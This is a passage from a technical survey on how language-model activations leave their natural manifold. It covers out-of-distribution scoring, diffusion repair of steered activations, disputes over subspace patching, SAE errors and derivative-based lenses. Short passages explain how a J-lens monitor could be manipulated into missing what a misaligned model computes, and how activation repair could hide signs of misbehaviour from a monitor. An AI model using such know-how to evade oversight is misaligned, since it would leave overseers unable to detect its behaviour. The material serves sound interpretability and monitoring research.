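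Distance can even rank inputs in the wrong order. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) used nine numbers to summarise how each text's activations change across the layers of Qwen3-0.6B, then measured their Mahalanobis distance from a reference set of harmless texts. For hate speech, the AUROC was 0.444, below the chance level of 0.5, so hateful texts tended to be closer to the reference set than harmless texts of similar length. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine numbers.

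The reason is that a group's average squared distance has two parts. If the group has mean $\nu$ and covariance $C$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[D^2]=(\nu-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\nu-\mu)+\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}C).$$

In one dimension, a reference group with variance 1 has an average squared distance of 1 from its own centre. A group centred half a unit away, with variance 0.25, has an average squared distance of only 0.5 from that centre. Similarly, the hateful texts had a more distant centre but less spread than the harmless texts. When Saghir widened the hateful texts' spread to match, the AUROC rose to 0.545.

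The ranking was in the right direction for spam and jailbreaks. Differences in text length can also inflate AUROC. A different score's AUROC on spam fell from 0.919 to 0.530 once the texts being compared had similar lengths. Text far from the harmless reference set may also still be familiar to the network, whose training data probably included plenty of hateful text.

Many detectors first average a text's activations over its tokens, as *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) does to screen prompts. *AP-OOD* (2026) shows that averaging can erase the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. For example, two tokens with values 1 and −1 have the same average as two tokens with value 0. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which monitors models that control robots, avoids this problem by scoring each token position separately and keeping the highest score.

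### A diffusion model of activations

All these measures give a score, but moving an activation back also requires a direction. The Generative Latent Prior (GLP), which Luo and colleagues trained on one billion activations, provides one. It is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, and is trained to remove noise.

Each training example starts from a real activation $z_0$, rescaled so that every coordinate has mean zero and variance 1. The procedure draws a noise vector $\epsilon$ from a standard Gaussian and a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

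$$z_t=(1-t)\,z_0+t\,\epsilon.$$

The network $\hat u$ receives $z_t$ and $t$, and training minimises its squared error in predicting the difference between the noise and the activation:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat u(z_t,t)-(\epsilon-z_0)\rVert^2.$$

Subtracting $t\,\hat u$ from $z_t$ gives an estimate of the clean activation. To generate a new activation, one starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and moves to $t=0$ in small steps given by $z_{t'}=z_t+(t'-t)\,\hat u(z_t,t)$.

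The activations came from web text in the FineWeb collection, at layer 7 of the smaller Llama model and layer 15 of the larger. The network processes one token's activation at a time. For the smaller Llama, Luo and colleagues trained versions with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters, and the loss followed a power law in the number of arithmetic operations $C$ used for training:

$$L(C)=0.52+435.1\,C^{-0.169}.$$

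Each 60-fold increase in compute halves the gap between the loss and its lower limit of 0.52. Some loss is unavoidable because the exact noise added to a vector can't be determined from the noisy vector alone. The formula gives a loss of about 0.76 for the largest version.

If the rescaled activations were Gaussian with variances $\lambda_i$ along their principal directions, the lowest possible loss per coordinate would be $\tfrac{\pi}{2}$ times the average of $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, or 1.57 if the coordinates are independent. A loss of 0.76 therefore shows that the activations have a lot of structure. But correlations alone could produce the same loss if they made the average of $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ about 0.48, so a low loss isn't evidence of a curved manifold.

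Luo and colleagues checked the quality of 50,000 generated activations with the Fréchet distance, which compares two samples through their means and covariances:

$$\mathrm{FD}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

The lower bound below is the distance between two samples of real activations:

| Source of activations | Smaller Llama ($d=2{,}048$) | Larger Llama ($d=4{,}096$) |
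|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| GLP, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.68 | – |
| GLP, 0.9 billion | 0.61 | – |
| GLP, 1.7 billion | 0.55 | – |
| GLP, 3.3–3.4 billion | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

GLP came closer to the real distribution than SAE reconstructions did, even though it started from pure noise and the SAEs started from real activations. The advantage was much smaller for the larger Llama, where GLP's distance was more than twice the lower bound.

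The Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances, so a Gaussian with the right covariance would score close to the lower bound. Finlayson and colleagues found that later layers process such vectors differently from natural activations. A stricter test would pass GLP's samples through later layers and check whether their norm growth matches that of natural activations.

The other check does use the later layers. Luo and colleagues mixed real activations from the larger Llama with noise at $t=0.5$, removed the noise with GLP, and put the results back. This raised the language model's loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for an SAE's reconstructions. The process therefore preserves natural activations fairly well. The comparison with the SAE is less informative, because GLP starts from a noisy vector that still contains partial information about every coordinate, while the SAE has to reconstruct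 the activation from a few active features.

### Repairing a steered activation

The same procedure repairs steered activations:

1. Add the steering vector to the activation, and rescale the result as in training.
2. Mix it with an equal amount of noise, which corresponds to $t=0.5$.
3. Remove the noise with GLP in 20 steps, from $t=0.5$ down to 0.
4. Undo the rescaling and put the activation back into the model.

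The noise drowns out small, unnatural details, and GLP fills them in with natural ones, while large features of the activation remain visible. How much of a push survives can be worked out for Gaussian activations. If natural activations have variance $\lambda$ along the direction of the push, the repaired activation keeps on average a share

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}}$$

of it. This is 99.5% for a variance of 100, 71% for a variance of 1 and 10% for a variance of 0.01. So the repair mostly removes displacement in directions in which natural activations hardly vary. More noise means a stronger correction. At $t=0.8$, only 24% of a push survives in a direction with variance 1.

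Diffusion repair can return an activation to a curved manifold when a Gaussian correction can't. If natural activations form a ring, for example, the ring's centre is the most typical point of a Gaussian fitted to them, so a Gaussian correction leaves an activation there. Diffusion repair first adds noise, which moves the activation off the centre in a random direction. A well-trained diffusion model then moves it to a nearby part of the ring. The result is a natural activation, but its position on the ring is random.

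Luo and colleagues tested the repair on three kinds of steering: towards 500 random SAE features, towards personas such as evil or sycophantic ones, and towards positive sentiment. A language model graded most of the outputs for fluency and how strongly they expressed the target concept. At a given level of fluency, text generated with the repair generally expressed the concept more strongly. The repair helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation. GLPs trained with more compute also gave better results.

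In one comparison, the model continued the phrase "as a young child," while being steered towards positive sentiment. Without repair, it repeated a sentence about being a very good student, and with repair, it described a story about a little girl. The two settings had equal average fluency, although the steering vector was 1.6 times as long as a typical activation with repair and 1.2 times as long without it.

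The repair undoes part of the push, so that difference in length isn't itself a benefit. If the repair kept three quarters of the push, the two settings would push equally far. The stronger expression of the concept at equal fluency is better evidence of a benefit. But it doesn't show that the repair needs a diffusion model, because the comparison was with unrepaired steering, not with a simple correction that shrinks each direction according to its variance.

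### What the repair can lose

GLP takes one token's activation without its context, so it treats an activation the same way whether the preceding text makes it common or impossible. The main version also covers only one middle layer. A version trained on all 16 layers of the smaller Llama had a Fréchet distance of 0.66 at the middle layer, compared with 0.55 for one trained only on that layer.

What counts as natural depends on the training text. When Luo and colleagues applied the GLP for the larger Llama to that model's instruction-tuned version, the added loss rose from 0.051 to 0.086. It could be higher still for activations from specialised code or a rare language.

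The repair also can't distinguish an unnatural artefact from rare content. A concept that seldom appears in web text adds little variance, so the Gaussian calculation predicts that the repair erases most of it. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* found the clearest signs of misbehaviour in these low-variance directions, so repairing activations before passing them to a monitor could hide the signs it is meant to detect. The average added loss of 0.051 is weak evidence about this risk, because ordinary text contains few such cases.

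Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, trained GLPs on activations from ESM-2, a model that predicts the amino acids in proteins. They steered its smallest version towards higher or lower hydrophobicity, charge and instability, rewriting 10% of each protein in each of 30 rounds. Steering up and steering down gave clearly different proteins at most of the strengths tested when the activations were repaired, but only at the highest strengths when they were not.

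Steering raised GLP's diffusion loss on the edited activations, and a single repair brought it back down. This test is somewhat circular because the same model was used to make the repair and to evaluate it. Hinjos and Urcelay then ran the finished proteins through the unmodified ESM-2 and measured the loss again. The proteins made with repair looked no more natural than those made without it, and their predicted folding quality was equally mediocre. Hinjos and Urcelay attribute this to the repeated rewriting rather than to GLP. Repair alone also shifted the measured properties, so they had to subtract its effect to see what steering did.

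### Flows that steer directly

Other methods from 2026 build the target into the flow, so they need no separate repair. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a flow model that takes a written description, such as "Be helpful", as an extra input. To edit an activation, it runs the flow partway back towards noise under a description of the current behaviour, then forward again under a description of the desired behaviour. Unlike GLP's repair, this adds no random noise, so if the two descriptions are the same, the activation should return almost unchanged.

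On a test of persona traits, Shi and colleagues report that their method had the highest trait scores of those they compared in all three language models. But the score counts only responses above a minimum level of coherence, so producing many incoherent responses doesn't lower it. They didn't compare their method with GLP, so the results don't show which works better.

In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a flow called FLAS to make the language model produce suitable text, rather than to produce realistic activations. FLAS moves each activation in three steps that depend on the activation, the other tokens and a description of the concept. They tested it on AxBench, which combines grades for concept, instruction-following and fluency into a score out of 2. For concepts absent from training, FLAS scored 1.02 in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.76 for prompting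 the model to use the concept. In Gemma-2-9B, FLAS scored 1.11 and prompting scored 1.09.

In the smaller model, one step scored 0.84, while three and ten steps both scored 1.02. Steering with a fixed difference of averages scored only 0.18, even on concepts with their own training examples, so most of the improvement seems to come from fitting the push to each activation and concept rather than from following a curved path. Jin and colleagues don't measure how far the steered activations are from natural ones. GLP's diffusion loss could measure this, which would show whether good steering requires natural activations.

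## Interpretability methods that create or depend on off-manifold states

Researchers can judge a steering edit by the text the model produces. That isn't enough when they edit activations to learn how the model works, because an edit can produce the expected output through a mechanism that the unedited network never uses.

### Patches that leave the natural region

Suppose the natural activations of one class fill a disc of radius $r$. Grant and colleagues take two points on its edge, at $(r,0)$ and $(0,r)$ from the centre, and combine the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other. The result is $(r,r)$, at a distance of

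$$\sqrt{r^2+r^2}=r\sqrt2$$

from the centre. This is 41% further out than any natural activation of that class.

They also prove more generally that swapping coordinates between points of a set always gives another point of the set only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. Among convex sets, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes have this property. For any other convex set, some swaps must give points outside it, though not necessarily most. Swapping coordinates between two random points of the disc gives a point outside it about 9% of the time.

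Grant and colleagues then measured how far three methods move activations in language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One adds the difference between two average activations, as ordinary steering does, and another replaces activations with their SAE reconstructions. The third is *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). To use DAS, a researcher proposes a variable that the network might compute, such as which of two names came first in a sentence. DAS then uses gradient descent to find a set of directions in activation space. Swapping the activation's components along these directions between two runs should change the output as if the variable had changed.

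Grant and colleagues compared edited and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, the average distance that the points of one sample would have to move to coincide with another sample. For all three methods, the edited activations were further from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. As the researchers acknowledge, this doesn't make the methods invalid.

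### Harmless and harmful divergence

A displacement $v$ is harmless if it doesn't change the next layer's output. If that layer multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$ and $Wv=0$, then $W(h+v)=Wh$, however unnatural $h+v$ is. A displacement can also be harmless because it doesn't change the combined output of all the later layers. Suppose that output depends only on the sign of one coordinate, and in natural text this coordinate is near 1 when a second coordinate is low and near 5 when the second is high. Patching a 1 into an activation whose second coordinate is high creates a combination that never occurs in natural text, but the output stays the same because the sign is still positive.

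Grant and colleagues stress that whether a displacement is harmful depends on what researchers are claiming. A displacement that leaves the final output unchanged may still alter the layers in between, which matters for claims about those layers.

They also construct a small network in which an edit does mislead. It takes activations with four coordinates and has three ReLU units:

$$u_1=\max(0,\;0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5)$$
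$$u_2=\max(0,\;h_2-0.5)$$
$$u_3=\max(0,\;h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$$

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. The difference between the class averages is $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0,\,-0.5)$, and the last two rows show what happens when one adds it to the class B activations:

| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
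| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits turn class B into class A, but the first works only through $u_3$, which is zero for every natural activation. Its success therefore doesn't show that the difference vector captures how the network normally distinguishes the classes.

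To confirm that the unnatural state caused the change, Grant and colleagues move the edited activation to the nearest point between the two natural class A activations. That point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), has a score of zero, so the effect disappears. But it is the average of the two class A activations, and the network doesn't assign even that average to class A. The projection therefore replaced one unnatural activation with another, which makes the result harder to interpret.

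An edit can also have effects only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a class C to the network, whose score is $u_3$ plus a number supplied by the context, minus 1. The unedited network chooses C only when the context number exceeds 1.25, and the first edit lowers this threshold to 0.75. A researcher who tested the edit only in contexts below 0.75 would not see this change.

Their proposed remedy is an extra term in the DAS training objective. For each patch, they average natural activations in which the variables already have the values that the patch should create. If $h^*$ is this average and $\hat h$ is the patched activation, the term is

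$$\tfrac12\lVert\hat h-h^*\rVert^2-\tfrac12\cos(\hat h,h^*).$$

Minimising this term pulls the patched activation towards the average in both position and direction. In a model based on Llama, a small weight on the term reduced the earth mover's distance while DAS kept its accuracy, which is the share of patches that produce the predicted answer.

They tested a modified version on a small classifier of synthetic vectors, where they knew the two relevant directions. Used alone, it cut the distance along those directions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The directions it found also worked better on groups of classes that DAS hadn't trained on. Across 30 training runs, smaller distances correlated with higher accuracy on those classes ($R^2=0.73$).

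The method requires labelled examples of every combination of values. Its target is an average, which can lie off a curved manifold, so a patch could match the target exactly and still be unnatural. Grant and colleagues warn that reducing the distance may not remove hidden pathways.

### The dispute over subspace patching

DAS is prone to a more specific error, according to Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Patching along a single direction $v$ of length 1, from a source activation $s$ into a target activation $t$, gives

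$$\hat t=t+(v\cdot s-v\cdot t)\,v.$$

This changes the output as intended only if $s$ and $t$ differ along $v$ and later layers respond to changes along $v$. Makelov and colleagues point out that $v$ can get these two properties from two unrelated directions: a *disconnected* one, which varies between inputs but does not affect later layers, and a *dormant* one, which would affect later layers but hardly varies between natural inputs.

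They illustrate this with a network that takes a number $x$, computes the hidden activation $(x,0,x)$ and outputs

$$y=0\cdot h_1+2h_2+h_3=x.$$

Here $h_1$ is disconnected, $h_2$ is dormant and $h_3$ carries the signal. Patching from the run with $x=5$ into the run with $x=1$, along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, changes the hidden activation to $(3,2,1)$ and the output to $2\times2+1=5$, as if the patch had transferred the input. But $h_3$, the only coordinate that normally affects the output, is still 1. The output changed because the difference in $h_1$, which does not affect the output, moved $h_2$ to a value it never takes in an unpatched run.

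In GPT-2 small, an MLP block computes 3,072 neuron values and multiplies them by a matrix that returns 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron values are therefore disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect the block's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and break off just as John hands something over, which GPT-2 completes with "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction that encodes which name came first, once in the neuron values of an MLP block and once in the residual stream. Earlier work had found that this MLP block contributes little to the task. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched along what was left. A drop of 100% in the preference for the right name means that the model is, on average, indifferent between the two names:

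| Patch | Drop in preference for the right name | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, all neuron values | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

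The MLP direction lost most of its effect, and patching all the neuron values had no useful effect. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. Every direction in the residual stream is connected to at least one later component, so for the residual-stream test Makelov and colleagues instead removed the directions that do not affect three attention heads important for the task.

As a control, they replaced the MLP block's weights with random numbers and found a direction among its neuron values with an even stronger effect on the model's behaviour. Random weights can't store anything the model has learned about names, so the effect of such a patch is poor evidence that the block represents names.

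The same problem affects methods for editing facts. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find MLP directions that make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This effect also vanished when they removed the disconnected part. They showed that a popular way of rewriting a fact in a model's weights is nearly equivalent to this kind of edit, which could explain why such rewriting works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

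Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test also rejects good directions. Their example is $h_3$, the direction that carries the signal in the toy network. The output ignores the part $(0,-0.4,0.8)$ of this direction. Patching with the remainder, $(0,0.4,0.2)$, gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction loses 80% of its effect.

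That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line the remainder spans, which amounts to rescaling it to length 1, and the output is then 5. Rescaling therefore removes the loss in this example, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the loss larger. The rescaled test is still no better here, because the illusory direction also gives 5. The output is a single number, so only the direction $(0,2,1)$ is connected to it, and both remainders point that way. The toy network therefore can't be used to tell whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues concede that the network's labels are partly arbitrary, since rotating the hidden coordinates can make the illusory direction take the role of $h_3$.

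Distance from natural activations doesn't distinguish the two directions either. Natural activations in the toy network have the form $(x,0,x)$. Patching $h_3$ gives $(1,0,5)$, which is 2.83 from the nearest natural activation, while the illusory patch gives an activation only 2.45 away. Wu and colleagues write that patches stay within the set of activations that inputs can produce, which is true of patching a whole activation but not of patching a single coordinate.

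The results from GPT-2 are better evidence. Wu and colleagues got similar numbers with their own code, with about 70% of answers switched in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block. They read the 4% as a failure to find anything. They also argue that the drop in preference is misleading, since moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a 50% drop. But GPT-2's preferences in this task are much stronger. The right name starts out about 33 times as likely as the wrong one, and a drop of 46.7% would reduce that to about 6.5 times. The effect is real but too weak to change most answers.

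Their objection to the fact-editing experiment is stronger. There, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce one fixed answer, so its success is little evidence of how the model recalls facts in general. The experiment with names used new names and sentence templates for testing, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

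Both groups therefore agree that the MLP block carries little information about name order. They disagree about whether a patch that exploits disconnected directions is an illusion or, as Wu and colleagues prefer, a fact about the network's geometry. Either way, a successful patch shows that the network can produce a behaviour from the patched state, but showing that it normally produces the behaviour this way requires further evidence.

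### SAE reconstruction errors

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) recounts Gurnee's finding from the same year that SAE reconstructions raise a model's loss more than random errors of the same length do. In the residual stream of GPT-2 small, the reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced only one token's activation, so it doesn't come from errors that add up across a text. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random error, while others did far more.

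Random errors of equal length are a lenient comparison, because they are spread evenly across all directions. In the earlier cloud, with a standard deviation of 1 in 20 directions and 0.01 in the other 748, a random error has 2.6% of its squared length in the 20 main directions, compared with 99.6% for an error with the same covariance as the activations. If later layers depend mostly on the main directions, the error that matches the activations' covariance does much more damage at the same length.

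In 2024, Lee and Heimersheim compared SAE errors with more realistic baselines of this kind, and Giglemiani and colleagues report that the errors were no longer pathologically large by that comparison. The reconstructions still harm the model, but the claim that they are unusually harmful for their size depends on the baseline.

SAE errors are not random. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger SAEs also mostly reconstruct activations poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones. The half of the error that can't be linearly predicted may be "introduced error", which the SAE itself creates.

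An SAE's reconstruction error can be predictable and still lead off the manifold. If an SAE moved every point of a circle 10% closer to the centre, the error would be perfectly predictable, but it would be normal to the circle at every point.

$R^2$, the usual measure of reconstruction quality, can improve even when the reconstruction error grows. It is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the activations. If the squared error doubles from 1 to 2 while the variance rises from 10 to 40, $R^2$ improves from 0.90 to 0.95. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an informal research log, describes this pattern in the middle layers of models of increasing size. At a fixed number of active features, $R^2$ went up while the reconstructions preserved the models' behaviour less well.

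### Reading activations through derivatives

Some gradient-based methods depend on off-manifold behaviour even though they never put an unnatural activation into the network. A derivative describes how the output would change if the activation moved slightly, and most directions lead off the manifold.

The *J-lens*, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses derivatives to translate an activation into words. It builds on the older logit lens, which takes the matrix $U$ that turns final activations into token scores and applies it to an earlier layer. The J-lens first multiplies the activation by an average Jacobian:

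$$\text{scores}=U\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\right]h_\ell,$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and $h_L$ is the activation at the final layer, at the same token or a later one. The average covers many texts. When a model answers a question in two steps, for instance, the lens may give a high score to the unstated intermediate answer.

Mackey and colleagues split each Jacobian into a tangent part, the response to movement along the activation manifold, and a normal part, the response to movement off it. The model's outputs on natural data determine the tangent part but not the normal part.

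The unit circle shows how much freedom this leaves. Let activations be spread evenly around it, and compare the functions

$$f=x_1,\qquad g=x_1-x_1\,(x_1^2+x_2^2-1).$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ are equal everywhere on the circle, because the bracket is zero there. However, the average derivative over the circle is $(1,0)$ for $f$ and $(0,0)$ for $g$, so a lens built from $g$ would output zero for every activation. The part of the derivative tangent to the circle averages $(\tfrac12,0)$ for both functions.

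Mackey and colleagues prove a theorem that generalizes this. It assumes that the natural activations lie on a smooth, properly embedded manifold $\mathcal M$ with fewer dimensions than the space around it, and that the later layers compute a smooth function $f$ whose derivative has a finite average. Let $B$ be any matrix that maps to zero every direction that is tangent to $\mathcal M$ at almost all natural activations. Then some smooth function $g$ equals $f$ everywhere on $\mathcal M$, but the average normal part of its derivative equals the average for $f$ with $B$ added. If $\mathcal M$ is a circle, no fixed direction is tangent almost everywhere, so $B$ can be any matrix. On a straight line, $B$ must map the line's own direction to zero, because that direction is tangent at every point.

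The theorem covers smooth functions in general and doesn't guarantee that a transformer's weights can produce $g$. It also requires activations to lie exactly on $\mathcal M$. If they are scattered slightly around it, $f$ and $g$ give slightly different outputs on natural data. However, Mackey and colleagues altered such a readout in a language model while leaving the model's outputs almost unchanged. If a J-lens is used as a safety monitor, such a change could make it miss what a misaligned model is computing.

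Anders and colleagues proved in 2020 that one can change the gradients used to explain an image classifier's decisions without changing its outputs on real images. They found that keeping only the part of the gradient tangent to the data manifold was a robust defence against this manipulation.

The same defence works poorly for the J-lens. Mackey and colleagues tested it on 371 prompts in which the lens should reveal a particular word, such as an intermediate answer, a coming rhyme or the correct form of a misspelt word. They recorded the word's rank among all tokens, where 1 is best. The median ranks were:

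| Derivative used | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 2 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 24 | 14 | 5 |
| Tangent part only | 84 | 125 | 34 |
| Normal part only | 46 | 13 | 6 |

Mackey and colleagues attribute the poor result to cancellation. Tangent directions vary between activations, so the tangent parts partly cancel in the average. At layer 24 of Qwen, the tangent part of a single Jacobian was typically 46% as large as the whole, but the average tangent part was only 16% as large as the average Jacobian. A weaker average is also more sensitive to which texts happen to be sampled. In Qwen, the tangent-only lens improved notably when they averaged over more text, so the table may understate how well it can perform.

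Projecting the activation instead of the derivative worked much better. When Mackey and colleagues applied the full lens to the tangent part of each activation, the typical rank improved from 462 to 137 in Qwen and from 24 to 19 in Llama. (These figures average the medians of six test sets, so they differ from those in the table.) The tangent part seems to hold most of what the lens can read. The lens still needs normal derivatives to read it, because a direction that is tangent at one activation may be normal at many of the others in the average. Projecting the activation does not protect against manipulation, since the lens still contains those derivatives.

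In OLMo and Llama, a lens made only from derivatives normal to the manifold works about as well as the full lens. If these derivatives depended only on accidents of training, that lens should give nonsense. So very close to natural activations, the network's response to leaving the manifold is meaningful, even though its outputs on natural data don't require it to be.

The conclusion depends on uncertain estimates of the tangent directions. Mackey and colleagues found the directions in which neighbouring token embeddings vary and traced these through the earlier layers. A second estimate, from neighbouring activations, barely overlapped with the first in OLMo. Natural activations may therefore vary along some of the directions treated as normal.

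### Checks for an intervention experiment

A simple control for patching a direction is to patch the component's whole activation separately and compare the effects. The whole activation is a combination of neuron values that a real input produced. If patching the direction works but patching the whole activation doesn't, as in GPT-2's MLP block, the effect probably depends on a combination that real inputs don't produce. Repeating the search with random weights in the component shows whether the method finds a working direction even when the component has learned nothing. Testing on new examples helps rule out directions that only fit the training pairs.

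One can also check for units that become active only after the edit. This detects the problem in both small networks above, where $u_3$ and $h_2$ are zero on all natural data. It is more informative than measuring distance, which was larger for the good direction than for the illusory one.

To check whether a displacement matters, Grant and colleagues suggest the following procedure:

1. Find the natural activations of the intended class that are closest to the edited one.
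2. Use PCA to fit a flat surface through them, and project the edited activation onto it.
3. Subtract the projection from the edited activation, which leaves the displacement.
4. Add this displacement to many natural activations and measure how much the outputs change.

In their small network, the first edit displaces the fourth coordinate by −0.5. Adding this displacement to the natural activation (1, 0, 1, 0) raises the score from 0.25 to 0.5 and activates $u_3$, so the procedure correctly flags the edit as harmful. It would miss the illusory patch in the other toy network, because it tests only outputs and that patch produces the right output through the wrong mechanism. The natural activation for an input of 5 is $(5,0,5)$, and the patched one differs from it by $(-2,2,-4)$, which changes the output by $2\times2-4=0$.

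For edits with no obvious natural counterpart, one can repair the edited activation with a model such as the Generative Latent Prior and check whether the effect remains. For SAEs, the relevant comparison is between the rise in the model's loss caused by the reconstruction and the rise caused by an error of the same length with realistic covariance. A J-lens reading needs support from a method that doesn't use off-manifold derivatives, such as patching in a whole activation from a text that contains the suspected concept.

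## Unusual and adversarial inputs

Most people who use a model can choose its inputs but can't edit its activations. Unusual inputs are therefore the most common way for a deployed network's activations to leave the manifold, if inputs can cause this at all.

### Which activations a prompt can produce

In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) searched for prompts that push an activation as far as possible in a chosen direction. Their method starts from random 12-token prompts, uses gradients to pick promising replacements for single tokens, and keeps the best variants. It also tracks each prompt's cross-entropy, which is low when a language model predicts the text well.

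The search covered 50 random directions at each of seven layers of Pythia-12B, whose activations have 5,120 coordinates. The comparison was with the best matches to the same directions in 100 million tokens of ordinary text. With no limit on cross-entropy, the search found prompts whose activations went further along the directions than those of any text in the sample. Prompts about as predictable as ordinary text did about as well as the best matches in the sample, or slightly worse. The search did far better than random prompts at every layer, but its advantage was much smaller in the middle layers.

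This could mean that middle layers confine activations to fewer directions, or that the search works less well there, since swapping single tokens often gets stuck. For one neuron, the highest value found ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 runs, so the results are only lower bounds on how far prompts can reach. Getting far along one direction is much easier than producing a particular vector. If activations varied equally in all 5,120 coordinates, a typical one would be about 72 standard deviations from the mean. A prompt that reached 7.5 standard deviations along a random direction would then give an activation with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with that direction.

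*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different last-token activations. The squared distance between the two activations is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that separate the two prompts. With probability one, random starting weights fall outside the zero set and stay outside it after any finite number of gradient descent steps.

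In experiments on 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, no two prompts had the same last-token activation in any model tested. The smallest distance between two prompts' activations in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last.

But distinct activations can be atypical. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{94}$ prompts of 20 tokens, and the theorem implies that each has its own activation. Nearly all of these activations come from gibberish. The theorem also holds for a network with random weights, so it doesn't show whether a trained network handles these activations sensibly. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered random token sequences from GPT-2's activations just as accurately as meaningful sentences. The activations retain the information in both cases, but later layers may not use it well. Two distinct activations may also be so close that they produce almost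 the same output.

### Attacks that leave the image manifold

The oldest evidence of unreliable behaviour off the manifold comes from *adversarial examples*, which two groups reported independently in 2013. These are inputs, usually images, that have been changed so slightly that people hardly notice, but that a classifier gets wrong. A common explanation is that the change moves the image off the manifold of real images, where training did little to constrain the output. The bound Melamed and colleagues proved for simple networks is a version of this argument.

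Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested the explanation on a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, then shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. For a given letter and font, six numbers determine every pixel. They attacked classifiers of these images by changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, then looked for the point on the manifold nearest to each attacked image. That point was almost always the original image, so the attacks had moved the images nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

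This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random change to a 784-pixel image would also have 99.2% of its squared length perpendicular to a six-dimensional manifold. An attack could therefore leave the manifold almost at a right angle even if the classifier were no more sensitive in normal directions than in tangent ones.

Varying the amount of training data is a better test. Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on 250 to 40,000 images. Test errors became rarer as the training set grew, but ordinary attacks succeeded about as often. The off-manifold explanation predicts this, because more images from the same surface add no information about directions perpendicular to it. In the earlier two-coordinate example, more points on the line $x_2=0$ would not change the weight $c$. Training on attacked images did make the classifiers more robust, and with 1.5 to 2 times the data it could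 do so without reducing accuracy.

Adversarial examples also exist *on* the manifold. To find them, Stutz and colleagues changed the numbers that generate an image instead of its pixels. For datasets with no known generating process, they trained a separate generative model for each class, so that an altered 8 should still be an 8. The resulting changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8. These examples were much harder to find than regular adversarial examples, and they became rarer as test accuracy improved. Stutz and colleagues therefore regard them as ordinary generalisation errors, which an attacker finds by deliberately searching.

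### Dimples, and features that people can't see

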